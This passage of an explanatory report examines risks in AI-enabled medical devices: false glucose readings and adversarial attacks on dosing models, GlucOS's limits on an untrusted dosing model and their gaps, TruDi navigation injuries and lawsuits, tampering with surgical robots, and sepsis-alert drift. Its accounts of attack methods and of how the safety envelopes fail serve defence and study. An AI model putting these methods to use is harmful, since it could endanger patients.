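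In general, if the true glucose is G, the reading is R and the target is T, the patient ends up at

G − (R − T) = T − (R − G),

which is the target minus the sensor's error. The drop per unit cancels out, so patients who are more sensitive to insulin are no worse off under this rule, provided that the system has the right figure for them. With a target of 110, a reading that is 40 mg/dL too high is enough to bring the patient to the edge of hypoglycaemia.

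The calculation leaves out food and the glucose the body releases on its own, and it assumes that the pump delivers the whole dose. Many systems deliver a correction gradually. If a pump spread the 1.4 units over 30 minutes and a correct reading arrived after five, the pump would have delivered about 0.23 units by then, enough to lower glucose by about 12 mg/dL. One false reading therefore does little harm in such a system, and an attacker has to keep the readings false for longer to do more. If the reading stays at 180, the total can exceed 1.4 units, because the insulin appears not to be working and the software doses more.

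### Parts from several makers

An insulin app may have to work with equipment from many companies. For example, DreaMed Advisor Pro, an FDA-authorised app that recommends insulin doses, works with nine models of continuous glucose monitor and every approved finger-stick meter (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024, *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*).

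Flaws that look minor in one device can become serious in combination. Suppose an attacker can change the readings from a glucose meter but has no other data about the patient. The false values may not fit the patient's meals, and the software may reject them. If the attacker can also read data on the patient's phone, they can learn when the patient ate and how much insulin the patient took, and invent readings to match. Someone assessing the phone alone would rate read-only access as a fairly low risk.

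Elnawawy and colleagues examined 20 of the 521 devices with machine learning that the FDA had authorised by late 2022 to see how common such weaknesses are. The devices covered 13 of the 15 medical specialties on the FDA's list, because the public documents on dental and blood-testing devices contained too little information to use. For each device, the researchers looked for published attacks on its type of model and for known flaws in the equipment that feeds it data. They found a published attack for every type of model, and most of these attacks target the input of a finished model. The researchers had to guess the type of model in six cases. They also stress that an attack on a type of model does not prove that a particular product is vulnerable.

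The maker of IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease, had assessed the security of its own software but not of the compatible camera. That camera came with a computer running Windows 7, which has known flaws, including at least one that the vendor decided not to fix. The review also covered three diabetes products: d-Nav, WellDoc BlueStar and One Drop. The researchers listed no known flaws in third-party sensors for any of them, so an attacker would more likely go through Bluetooth or the internet connection.

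Combining parts from different makers can also cause malfunctions without an attacker. In August 2025, the pump maker Tandem began a recall covering 122,958 pumps, according to the FDA record copied by RegDataLab (2025). When a patient paired one of these pumps with Dexcom's G7 sensor, a software defect could trigger an unexpected automatic dose. Beta Bionics' iLet pump had a different problem with the same sensor. It could receive G7 readings late and then switch to dosing without them, according to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump* (2026). In that mode, the pump no longer corrected high or low glucose unless the user entered a blood test result.

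### An attack on a glucose prediction model

Elnawawy and colleagues also tested how much false readings could distort a learned model's predictions. The algorithm in DreaMed Advisor Pro is confidential, so they used a published neural network that predicts glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead from inputs including past readings, insulin doses and meals. The data came from six patients with type 1 diabetes over eight weeks. Without an attack, the network's predictions were typically off by about 18 mg/dL.

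The researchers assumed, but did not demonstrate, that an attacker had used a known Bluetooth weakness to intercept data between the sensor and the phone. The attacker could see the patient's meals and doses through a compromised phone, but could change only the sensor readings. A testing program searched for false readings that would make the model predict high glucose when the patient's glucose was normal or low. "High" meant above 125 mg/dL for a fasting patient and above 180 mg/dL after a meal. The success rate varied widely between patients.

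| True glucose | Timing | Success rate, least vulnerable patient | Success rate, most vulnerable patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fasting | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal | After a meal | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low | Fasting | 72.4% | 100% |
| Low | After a meal | 28.0% | 100% |

Attacks on fasting patients worked more often because the readings did not have to rise as far. Elnawawy and colleagues suspect that some patients were harder to attack because their richer histories made the model more robust. If so, the learned model is in one way safer than the simple dosing rule, which gives the wrong dose for any falsely high reading. Because the learned model also uses meals and earlier doses, it can sometimes resist a reading that doesn't fit them.

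The changes to the readings were much larger than the barely visible ones that fool image models. To make a fasting patient at 70 mg/dL look high, the attacker had to add at least 55 mg/dL. The researchers limited each altered reading to a range from 125 or 180 up to 499 mg/dL, but described no limit on how fast readings could change. A real product that rejected implausible jumps might therefore block some of these attacks. The experiment ended with the model's prediction, so it does not show what dose a commercial system would have given.

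### Looking for weak points before a device is sold

Checking every accessory by hand is slow. SAMD, a tool Hallajiyan and colleagues published in May 2026, automates part of the work so that a maker can do it while designing the device. It extracts the technologies named in a device's documents, such as Wi-Fi or a particular operating system. For each one, it retrieves up to ten of the most recent entries in a public database of security flaws. The language model GPT-4o then selects the flaws that could let someone feed false data to the AI component and outlines how an attack might proceed.

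The researchers tested SAMD on five FDA-cleared products: d-Nav, IDx-DR, a program that measures bone density from CT scans, one that assesses embryos, and one that measures pulse and breathing from video. SAMD found all 30 technologies named in the documents and retrieved 165 flaws. GPT-4o selected 57 of these as relevant, and the researchers confirmed 36 by hand, for a reported precision of 63.2%. For d-Nav, they confirmed only four of the nine selected flaws. Fourteen of the 36 confirmed flaws had no patch yet.

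Low precision mostly wastes some of an analyst's time. Missing a real flaw would be worse, and there is limited evidence on whether SAMD does so. The researchers checked 22 of the 108 flaws that GPT-4o had rejected and found none that mattered, but SAMD checks only the ten most recent flaws for each technology. It also can't find technologies that the documents leave out.

The other headline figure, 95.3% accuracy for the attack outlines, is less reliable. Two other language models judged the outlines, and an outline counted as correct only if both accepted every step. Nobody tried the attacks on a device. The figure is also an average of five product scores. Four products scored 100%, one of them on a single outline, while IDx-DR scored 76.5% and accounted for 17 of the 36 outlines. Counting each outline equally gives 32 correct out of 36, or about 89%. Hallajiyan and colleagues recommend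 that a person review the results.

### Confining a model that nobody trusts

Some flaws will not be found in advance, so Venugopalan and colleagues designed GlucOS assuming that some parts of the system are already malicious. GlucOS is an insulin delivery system that runs on an iPhone with a commercial sensor and pump. Patients can load any dosing model, including a neural network, and a small core program keeps the model's doses within safe limits.

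The envelope is based on the observation that, over a long enough period, every correct dosing algorithm delivers about the same total insulin, because the total depends on the patient's food and metabolism. Good algorithms differ mainly in timing. A model that predicts a meal can start the insulin early, which helps because insulin acts slowly, but it should then deliver less later.

Each time a reading arrives, GlucOS runs two models. The learned model predicts what will happen and calculates a delivery rate. A simple "safe" model calculates another rate using only the sensor readings and the insulin the patient has already received. The core program then adds up how far the learned model's rates have departed from the safe model's over the past three hours. If the total is within the limit, the pump uses the learned model's rate. Otherwise, the core program cuts that rate back to what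 the limit permits.

The limit is three hours' worth of background insulin, which a patient needs even without eating. Someone who needs 1 unit an hour could get up to 3 units early. At 50 mg/dL per unit, those 3 units would lower glucose by 150 mg/dL if nothing offset them. The design relies on the body releasing glucose over the next three hours and using up the extra insulin. Venugopalan and colleagues accept that a wrong prediction could still cause hypoglycaemia in the worst case.

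GlucOS also guards against a faulty or malicious pump driver, the software that translates an order such as "deliver 3 units" into messages for the pump. Such a driver could send that order twice, causing the pump to deliver 6 units. A checking program between the driver and the pump compares each insulin message with the original order. If the driver adds, changes or drops a message, the program blocks further commands and hands control to the patient. If the driver drops an order to cancel a dose, the program sends the cancellation itself, because the pump would deliver more insulin while waiting for the patient to act.

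GlucOS also compares the patient's glucose with the level its calculations predict. Glucose can fall faster than predicted if exercise makes the patient much more sensitive to insulin, or if the pump's tube accidentally enters a vein. If it falls at least 30 mg/dL per hour faster than predicted, GlucOS stops the insulin. If this continues for over two hours, GlucOS alerts the patient and switches to manual dosing. The phone also warns the patient whenever the recent trend points to hypoglycaemia within 15 minutes. This warning originally needed an internet connection, but the researchers moved it into the core program after one participant received no warnings on a canoeing trip.

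The team rewrote critical code in Dafny, a language made for formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input the specification allows. They found nine bugs. The core dosing algorithms were all correct, but there were bugs in places such as the user settings, which affected the algorithms in unexpected ways. The proofs apply to the Dafny version. The researchers translated the corrections back into the phone's code by hand and ran tests to confirm that the two versions matched.

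### How well the limits worked

In simulations with 21 virtual patients, Venugopalan and colleagues replaced the learned model with one that ordered ten times the proper dose. Without the limits, the patients spent all their time in hypoglycaemia, which would have killed real people. With the limits, they spent an average of 78.2% of the time in the healthy range, above the 70% that the American Diabetes Association recommends but below the 88.4% achieved under a properly working model. The published averages don't show how much of the protected patients' remaining time was dangerously low, and the team did not report testing subtler attacks.

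The researchers attached a real pump to a stuffed animal and altered the pump's driver to add, drop and change orders. The checking program caught every manipulation.

The evidence from people is limited, and none of it involved an attack. One person had used the full system since November 2023. In the first week that this person relied only on the learned model, time in range rose from 96.3% to 97.2%, but one week is short and such good control left little room for improvement. The core program used the safe model's orders 27% of the time, so the limits affected dosing even when the learned model was working normally.

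Over 90 days, the check for unexpectedly fast falls was triggered 9% of the time, but never for longer than 65 minutes at a stretch. The researchers reviewed the longer episodes from one week and found that exercise had caused them all. Six students used only the warnings for two months. Their average time in hypoglycaemia fell from 2.7% to 1.6%, but the study had no comparison group.

GlucOS assumes that the sensor, the pump hardware and the phone's operating system are sound, so the false reading of 180 in the dosing example would get past most of its defences. The safe model uses the same sensor as the learned one, so it would also call for insulin when the patient needs none. The limit on the learned model would not help, because it only restricts how far that model can depart from the safe one, and both would be wrong. A sensor stuck at 180 shows no drop, so neither the check for rapidly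 falling glucose nor the hypoglycaemia warning would trigger. Even the proof about the patient's actual glucose assumes that the sensor's error stays within the manufacturer's stated bounds.

If tampered pump hardware delivered more insulin than the software commanded and the sensor still worked, GlucOS could detect the rapid drop in glucose and warn the patient. But it could not rely on the pump to stop when commanded.

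A patient could still catch a false reading with a separate meter, but has less reason to use one now that many continuous monitors are meant to replace finger-stick tests.

### Recalls for faulty sensors, pumps and apps

False glucose readings can do serious harm even without an attacker. In November 2025, Abbott told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors because they read too low. By 7 January 2026, the company had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the faulty readings, according to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. HealthDay reported that about 3 million sensors were affected and that none of the deaths occurred in the United States.

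A falsely low reading can lead a patient to skip needed insulin or eat unnecessarily. If true glucose is 250 and the sensor shows 120, the dosing rule above gives 0.2 units instead of 2.8. The FDA relayed Abbott's advice to use a blood glucose meter when readings don't match symptoms or expectations, but this helps only if the patient notices something wrong.

Dosing software can also fail when the sensor is working. In February 2025, Tandem told users of one pump version to turn off Control-IQ+, its automatic dosing feature. When the pump lost its connection to the sensor and glucose was above 255 mg/dL at either end of the gap, the software misjudged the trend during the gap. *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (FDA, 2025) lists only 63 units, but the agency put the recall in its most serious class because the pump could deliver too much or too little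 insulin.

Some safety features cause harm by stopping insulin when they shouldn't. In November 2026 the FDA announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi pumps that falsely detected blockages and then suspended insulin until the user responded to the alarm. Newsroom America (2026) reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths as of 28 October. Designs like GlucOS also respond to some dangers by stopping insulin, which Venugopalan and colleagues recognise can be dangerous for a patient whose glucose is already high.

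Other recalls involved the pumps' mechanics. In March 2026 Insulet recalled about 1.24 million Omnipod 5 pods because some had a torn internal tube (RegDataLab, 2026). Insulin leaked into the pod, so the software could count doses that the patient never received. According to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1751-2026*, Medtronic's pumps could deliver too much insulin when the patient held the pump above the point where the tube enters the body, and too little when it was below.

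The phone is also a weak point. Popular Science's *FDA issues recall for diabetes app after over 200 reported injuries* describes a Tandem app that kept crashing and restarting in 2024, which drained the pump's battery over Bluetooth. At least 224 people reported complications. The first update did not fix the problem for everyone, and FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* records another update that August. In February 2025 the FDA warned that patients were missing alarms they thought they had switched on. The nursing organisation AONL (2025) reported that some of these cases may have contributed to serious harm, including deaths.

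None of these recalls involved an attack, and the notices do not suggest that a learned model caused the harm. The faults were in sensors, ordinary software and moving parts, but an AI component that received the same false readings or controlled the same leaking pump would have been no safer.

### Security flaws, and whether anyone has used them

Unlike these faults, a security flaw does nothing until someone exploits it. Several insulin pumps have had such flaws. The FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* warned that a person nearby could connect wirelessly to the MiniMed 508 and Paradigm pumps and change how much insulin they delivered. Medtronic could not update these pumps, so the FDA recommended replacing them. In 2020 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a similar warning, reproduced by Vulners, about an Insulet pump.

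The flaw in Medtronic's newer 600 series, which the FDA announced in September 2022, was harder to exploit. 24x7 Magazine explained that an attacker had to be nearby while the patient was pairing the pump with another part of the system. A more recent flaw needs no radio equipment. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump, iLet Dosing Decision Software* (2026), a person holding an iLet pump could get past its lock screen and falsely announce a meal, which could cause severe hypoglycaemia. Beta Bionics first issued a notice in August 2025 and extended it in March 2026.

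These flaws let an attacker command the pump directly, without having to manipulate a model. Encryption, authentication and a working lock screen can fix them, but the updates have to reach the patient. ECRI, a patient safety organisation, points out that home users have to install updates and act on warnings themselves, often without a clinician's help, and that some miss the notices.

No malicious attack on a patient through an insulin pump, glucose sensor or dosing model is publicly known. The FDA knew of no harm to patients from the flaw in the older MiniMed pumps, and it said it had no reports related to the 600 series, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2022). Elnawawy and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had reported a real attack on a blood glucose management system.

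People have used insulin to kill, however. Chemistry World's *Insulin as a murder weapon* dates the first documented case to 1957, when investigators in Yorkshire at first thought Elizabeth Barlow might have drowned in her bath. The killer injected the insulin, which is still much simpler than attacking a pump. Like an altered scan, an attack through false readings could pass unnoticed, because the pump's log would show doses that were reasonable for the readings it received, and hypoglycaemia is common among people who take insulin.

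## A sinus surgery navigation system with machine learning: TruDi

Surgeons treat chronic sinusitis, a lasting inflammation of the air-filled cavities around the nose, by widening the narrow openings that drain them. They work through the nostrils and watch through an endoscope, a thin camera that shows only the surface in front of it. The brain, the eyes and the arteries that supply the brain lie behind bone, so surgeons may also use a navigation system, which displays the position of the instrument's tip on a scan of the patient's head.

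Acclarent, then a Johnson & Johnson company, launched TruDi in 2018 and added machine learning in 2021. The FDA later received reports alleging that TruDi had shown instruments in the wrong place during operations, and two patients who had strokes sued. The injuries happened in ordinary use, and nobody alleges an attack. It is still unclear whether the AI component contributed to them.

### Matching the patient to the scan

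Before the operation, staff load a CT or MRI scan into the system. The system then has to work out which point in the scan corresponds to which point in the patient's head, a step called registration. The surgeon touches reference points on the patient's face with a tracked probe, and the software looks for the rotation R and the shift t that best fit those points to the face in the scan. It can then convert any later position:

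position in scan = R × position in room + t.

TruDi uses a magnetic field to track the instrument's position in the room. According to the FDA clearance summary for the third version, which the consulting firm Innolitics reproduces, a pad generates the field, which induces a current in a small sensor in the instrument's tip. The software uses that current to calculate where the tip is, and a tracker on the patient's forehead lets it correct for head movements. The system shows the tip as an icon on the scan and updates its position ten times a second.

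### How an error of a few millimetres arises

TruDi's specification allows a root-mean-square error of 2 mm. This is the square root of the average squared error, so individual errors can be larger than 2 mm. If the errors follow a bell curve and are equally likely in every direction, a system that only just meets the limit is off by more than 2 mm in about 39% of readings and by more than 3 mm in about 8%. An analysis of a TruDi probe's clearance, also hosted by Innolitics, gives the limit "with 95% confidence", which does not mean that 95% of readings fall within 2 mm.

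In the manufacturer's tests, TruDi's error was below the limit. Its positions differed by 0.55 mm from those of a highly accurate robot. In a simulated operation that included registration, the error was 1.2 mm, so registration and the other steps probably add more error than the tracking does. The manufacturer submitted no measurements from patients.

Registration is harder on a living face because skin gives way. Suppose the probe presses the skin in by 2 mm on one side of the face, while the points on the other side, 60 mm away, are correct. The scan then fits the patient at a tilt of 2/60 of a radian, or about two degrees. A tilt moves each point in proportion to its distance from the pivot. The sphenoid sinus, the deepest of the sinuses, is roughly 70 mm behind the nostrils, so if the pivot is at the face, the error there is

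70 mm × 2/60 ≈ 2.3 mm.

Real software fits many points, which averages out part of such an error, but the display can still be accurate at the nose and wrong at the back of the sinuses.

Errors can also arise after a good registration, because the forehead tracker can slip and metal near the head can distort the magnetic field. The scan was also taken before the operation, so it still shows tissue the surgeon has since removed.

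The carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain, run along the side walls of the sphenoid sinus behind bone that can be less than a millimetre thick. The optic nerves are close by, and thin bone separates the top of the nose from the brain. If the display is wrong by 2 or 3 mm, it may show the instrument tip in open space when the tip is against the wall over an artery.

### What machine learning added in 2021

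Acclarent (2021) announced two functions that used a machine learning algorithm. TruSeg labels anatomical structures on the CT scan taken before surgery, and the system warns the surgeon when an instrument approaches one of them. TruPath calculates the shortest path that does not cross bone. Acclarent later connected the warnings to a cutting tool, the TruDi Shaver Blade, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *J&J MedTech launches new sinus procedure tool at Mount Sinai*.

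Neither function measures where the instrument is. The FDA (2020) cleared the second version of TruDi 20 months before the AI launch, and the summary for version 3 lists the tracking technology as unchanged from version 2. Version 3 let surgeons edit the labels by hand and see the path in three dimensions. Its summary does not mention machine learning. According to the database entry *K231862 TruDi® Navigation System V3 (FG-2000-00)*, the FDA cleared version 3 in July 2023 after 28 days.

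If the icon was in the wrong place, the more likely causes are therefore registration, tracking or conventional software. The AI component could still contribute to an injury even when the icon is in the right place. If TruSeg puts the edge of a structure in the wrong place, the warning may come too late. If it does not label a structure, there is no warning. Acclarent's announcement names the eyes and the brain as examples of labelled structures, but not the carotid arteries. A path that avoids bone can still pass close to an artery. The update that added the new functions could also have broken an existing one.

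### Reports to the FDA and two lawsuits

In February 2026, Reuters published an investigation of AI in medicine, which Tuoi Tre News reprinted as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). In TruDi's first three years or so, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one patient injury. After AI was added to the system, the agency received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of the injuries allegedly involved a wrong instrument position. Cerebrospinal fluid, which surrounds the brain, leaked from one patient's nose. In another case, the surgeon punctured the base of the skull.

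Two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both sued in Texas. Surgeon Marc Dean operated on Erin Ralph in Fort Worth in June 2022, using a small balloon to widen a sinus opening. Ralph's suit claims that TruDi misdirected Dean and that an injured carotid artery led to a blood clot. Dean performed the same kind of operation on Donna Fernihough in May 2023. Fernihough's suit alleges that a carotid artery "blew" and that a stroke followed the same day.

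Dean had been a consultant to Acclarent since 2014 and received more than $550,000 through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. But Fernihough's suit alleges that Dean warned the company about unresolved problems before it added the AI. It also alleges that Acclarent wanted AI as a marketing tool, lowered its safety standards to get the technology to market quickly, and set "as a goal only 80% accuracy" for some of it. Reuters could not verify the claims in either suit, and a court order protects the supporting material. Dean's lawyer declined to comment, citing patient privacy and the litigation.

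The 80% figure could mean that TruSeg labels one in five structures incorrectly, which would be worrying in a warning system. But it could also describe how much the computer's outline overlaps an expert's, which is how developers often score labels. For an artery 5 mm wide, an outline of the right size but 0.8 mm to one side would overlap by 80%. Neither measure describes the error in the instrument's position.

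### The companies' replies

Johnson & Johnson referred questions to Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024. Integra told Reuters that the FDA reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during an operation where an adverse event occurred. The company said there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the alleged injuries and either TruDi or its AI technology. It also said that Dean no longer consulted on TruDi and that its payments to Dean since the purchase had been for meals.

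Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. The clearance summary for version 3 is on Acclarent's letterhead but names another Johnson & Johnson company, Biosense Webster, as the applicant. Jeff Hopkins, Acclarent's president at the time of the AI launch, did not respond to Reuters.

### What the courts and the FDA have established

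Before suing, Ralph asked a Texas court to order Acclarent to testify under oath, to find out whether the cause was the surgeon, the specialist monitoring nerve signals during the operation, or a defect in the navigation system. The trial court agreed, but an appeals court reversed the order in June 2024 in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024). It held that Ralph had not shown why the benefit of the testimony outweighed the burden on Acclarent. It did not decide whether TruDi was defective.

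The dispute shows how little an injured patient can learn about an AI component. Ralph's lawyer was still trying to find out who had supplied it and whether anyone had checked that it was not making "predictive guesses" about the anatomy. Acclarent offered a written statement with the supplier's name and information about whether the FDA had approved the addition.

*Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (Mealey's, 2026) reported on 11 February that a federal judge in Fort Worth had urged both sides in an AI surgery case to settle a dispute over evidence themselves. The notice does not name the parties, but the details fit Fernihough's suit. No court is publicly known to have ruled on whether the AI component caused either injury.

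In September 2023 Acclarent told customers to stop using a particular curette, a scraping instrument, with one release of the TruDi software because the screen showed the curette's tip in the wrong place. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists possible harms including fluid leaks, impaired vision and damage to the skull base. The recall covered 141 units, and a new software version fixed the problem.

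The FDA gave the cause as "Software Design Change" and did not mention AI. The recall concerned only one instrument, the curette, which suggests that the software error involved the curette itself, such as a wrong value for the distance between its sensor and its tip. An error in labelling the patient's anatomy would not normally depend on the instrument used. The recall probably doesn't explain the two strokes either, since it did not concern the balloon used on Ralph, and Fernihough had the same kind of operation.

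### Whether the counts point to the AI component

Reports rose about ninefold, from between two and three a year (eight in about three years) to roughly 25 a year (at least 100 in about four years). The rise is large enough to deserve an investigation, but it could have happened even if the risk per operation stayed the same. For example, the count would rise ninefold if hospitals did three times as many operations with TruDi and staff became three times as likely to report a problem.

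Both changes are plausible. In the earlier period, TruDi was a new product and hospitals postponed much non-urgent surgery during the pandemic. The 2023 recall letter asked customers to report any problems with the affected equipment. The FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident, and the reports often lack the detail needed to find a cause.

The comparison also attributes everything that happened after September 2021 to AI. In that period, Acclarent also released other software and added new instruments, at least one of which was displayed incorrectly. Some of the reported operations may not have used TruSeg or TruPath at all. Two of the most serious injuries involved the same surgeon, so they are weaker evidence about the device than injuries at unrelated hospitals would be.

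None of this rules out the AI component as a cause. Many incidents are never reported to the FDA, so the true number of injuries may be higher than 10. Integra is right that a report does not establish a cause, but one would also expect "no credible evidence" of a connection if nobody had collected the evidence.

The most useful figure would be the number of operations per year with each software version, counted separately for the AI functions on and off. An analyst could then compare problems per 1,000 operations, ideally at the same hospitals before and after the update. The 2023 recall covered only 141 units, so the maker could probably obtain these numbers.

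To examine a single injury, investigators would need the original scan, the registration, the recorded instrument positions, and the labels and warnings shown on the screen. A scan taken after the operation would show the injury's location, which they could compare with the recording.

| What the recording shows | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|
| The icon was away from the injury | Registration, tracking or conventional software |
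| The icon was right, but a label was wrong and no warning came | AI component |
| The icon and label were right, and the warning came | The surgeon's decision, or a warning that was easy to miss |

Investigators may not have such recordings for the two stroke cases. Both operations took place before the FDA cleared version 3, and according to the clearance summary, version 2 did not support archiving patient data. Hospitals may still have the original scans, so experts could run them through the old software and check the labels it produces.

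### What a surgeon can notice

A false position looks the same on the screen as a true one. Surgeons can test the display by touching a landmark visible through the endoscope and checking that the icon is in the right place. This test reveals a large shift but can miss a tilt, because the easiest landmarks to recognise are near the front of the nose. With the two-degree tilt described above, a landmark 10 mm from the pivot would appear only 0.3 mm out of place, while the error in the sphenoid sinus would be 2.3 mm.

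Walker quotes Ralph's lawyer as saying that Dean's records showed the surgeon "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". The lawyer also said the company monitoring nerve signals had found that everything appeared to be working properly. If both statements are accurate, an experienced TruDi user had no sign of danger from the screen or the nerve monitoring. However, both statements come from one side in a lawsuit, and the records are not public.

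The proximity warnings could make a false position harder to notice, because a surgeon who expects an alarm near a dangerous structure may take silence as a sign of safety. The alarm uses the same registration and tracking as the icon, so if the calculated position is 3 mm too far from the brain, the instrument will be 3 mm closer to the brain than intended when the alarm sounds. A surgeon who doubts the display could check with an ultrasound probe that detects blood flow in a nearby artery.

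### Tampering with surgical robots

An attacker could exploit the same difficulty. TruDi accepts scans from discs, USB drives and the hospital network, so someone who altered a stored scan, as in the CT-GAN experiment, could change the map the surgeon relies on. In the best-known experiments on tampering in surgery, however, researchers attacked the movements of robots.

*To Make a Robot Secure* (Bonaci et al., 2015) describes attacks on the Raven II, a research robot that a surgeon operates from a console over a network. While volunteers used the robot to move small blocks, the researchers delayed, dropped or changed the commands sent from the console, which made the arms move jerkily or in ways the operator had not intended. They could also take over the robot or repeatedly trigger its emergency stop. No patient was involved, and the attacks did not require any AI in the robot.

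Encryption and authentication would block most of this interference, but not malware on the robot's own computer. *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (Alemzadeh et al., 2016) tested such malware on the same robot. The malware waited until the robot was in use, then changed the motor commands after the control software's safety checks had approved them. As a result, the arms jumped or the system halted.

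The researchers' defence used a model of the robot's mechanics to predict the effect of each command before the motors carried it out. It detected and blocked harmful commands with an average accuracy of 90%. This is useful for a research system, but a surgical robot executes many commands a second, so even a small share of errors could lead to a missed attack or an unnecessary halt during an operation.

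### The FDA's draft guidance on surgical robots

In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on what it expects makers of surgical robots to submit before sale. According to Kelly's *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (2026), the 50-page document covers topics including system delays, control of the instrument's position, visualisation, software, wireless links and cybersecurity. *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), by the insurer Medmarc, describes it as apparently the first formal FDA guidance on these robots.

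The draft applies to robots that a qualified practitioner directly controls or supervises. TruDi seems to fall outside it, because the surgeon holds the instrument and the system only displays where it is. The draft also leaves out autonomous robots and those whose console is outside the operating room, although the FDA notes that some of the draft's recommendations may be relevant to them. A remote console would give an attacker on the network more opportunities, and an autonomous robot could act on a false position without a surgeon to question it.

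The FDA held a two-day workshop on both kinds in early December, announced in its *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026). By then it had authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. Medmarc notes that ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, will also provide up to $175.3 million over five years for projects that include autonomous robots to treat strokes.

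Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA has made guidance on surgical robots and AI a priority for fiscal year 2027. The draft may change before then. According to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*, industry and patient groups have asked the agency to limit the draft's cybersecurity requirements and align it with other FDA guidance.

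## Sepsis alerts and the drift of hospital prediction models

A surgeon who doubts a navigation display can touch a visible landmark and check whether the icon appears in the right place. Hospital staff cannot check a prediction this way because the predicted event has not happened yet.

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About 1.7 million adults are hospitalized with it in the US each year, and each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality, according to Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Many hospitals therefore use software meant to detect sepsis early. One of the most common programs is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, which also supplies the electronic health records the model reads. The model's errors occurred in ordinary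 use, and nobody has blamed an attacker for them.

### From the patient's record to an alert

Every 15 minutes, the model scores each patient from 0 to 100 using data from the patient's record, including age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nurses' assessments and medicines. A higher score means a higher risk of sepsis, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance.

Each hospital chooses the score at which an alert prompts the clinician to consider treating a patient for sepsis. Some hospitals have a nurse examine the patient first. Many mute further alerts about the same patient for several hours.

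Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. Healthcare Innovation reported that Epic had built it with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model was a logistic regression, and its inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors often place because they already suspect an infection.

### The 2021 test at Michigan Medicine

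*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (about 7%). The model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it flagged, was 33%, and only 12% of the flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis.

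Staff had already recognised most of the sepsis cases that the model detected. Only 1 in 38 flagged hospitalisations, 183 in total, involved a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

Researchers usually summarise such a model's performance by the area under its receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's AUROC at Michigan was 0.63. Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

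The two sides had measured different things. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the study's senior author said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise. The Michigan team also left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened, which matters a great deal because the model uses antibiotic orders as an input. Dutta and colleagues cite a later study in which the first version's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began, which suggests that much of the model's apparent accuracy came from doctors already suspecting sepsis.

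The Michigan result does not establish drift. The training data were several years old, but they also came from other hospitals, and the study did not compare the model's performance at Michigan with its earlier performance there.

### More alerts from fewer patients

The arrival of COVID-19 caused a much clearer change. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the first version's alerts in four health systems, allowing at most one per patient per day. From three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

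Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. If hospitals had lost only patients who never triggered alerts, the daily share of patients with an alert would have risen from 9% to about 14%, and the number of alerts would have stayed at 953. The share actually rose to 21%, which means many patients must also have had higher scores than the patients they replaced.

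The researchers did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Some of the additional patients may well have had sepsis, but the usual response to an alert is meant for bacterial infections, and antibiotics do not treat a virus. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, less than a month after its first COVID-19 patient.

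### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version that replaced the logistic regression with a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Epic trained the model on the Sepsis-3 clinical definition, which combines signs of organ failure with orders for antibiotics and a laboratory culture. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records.

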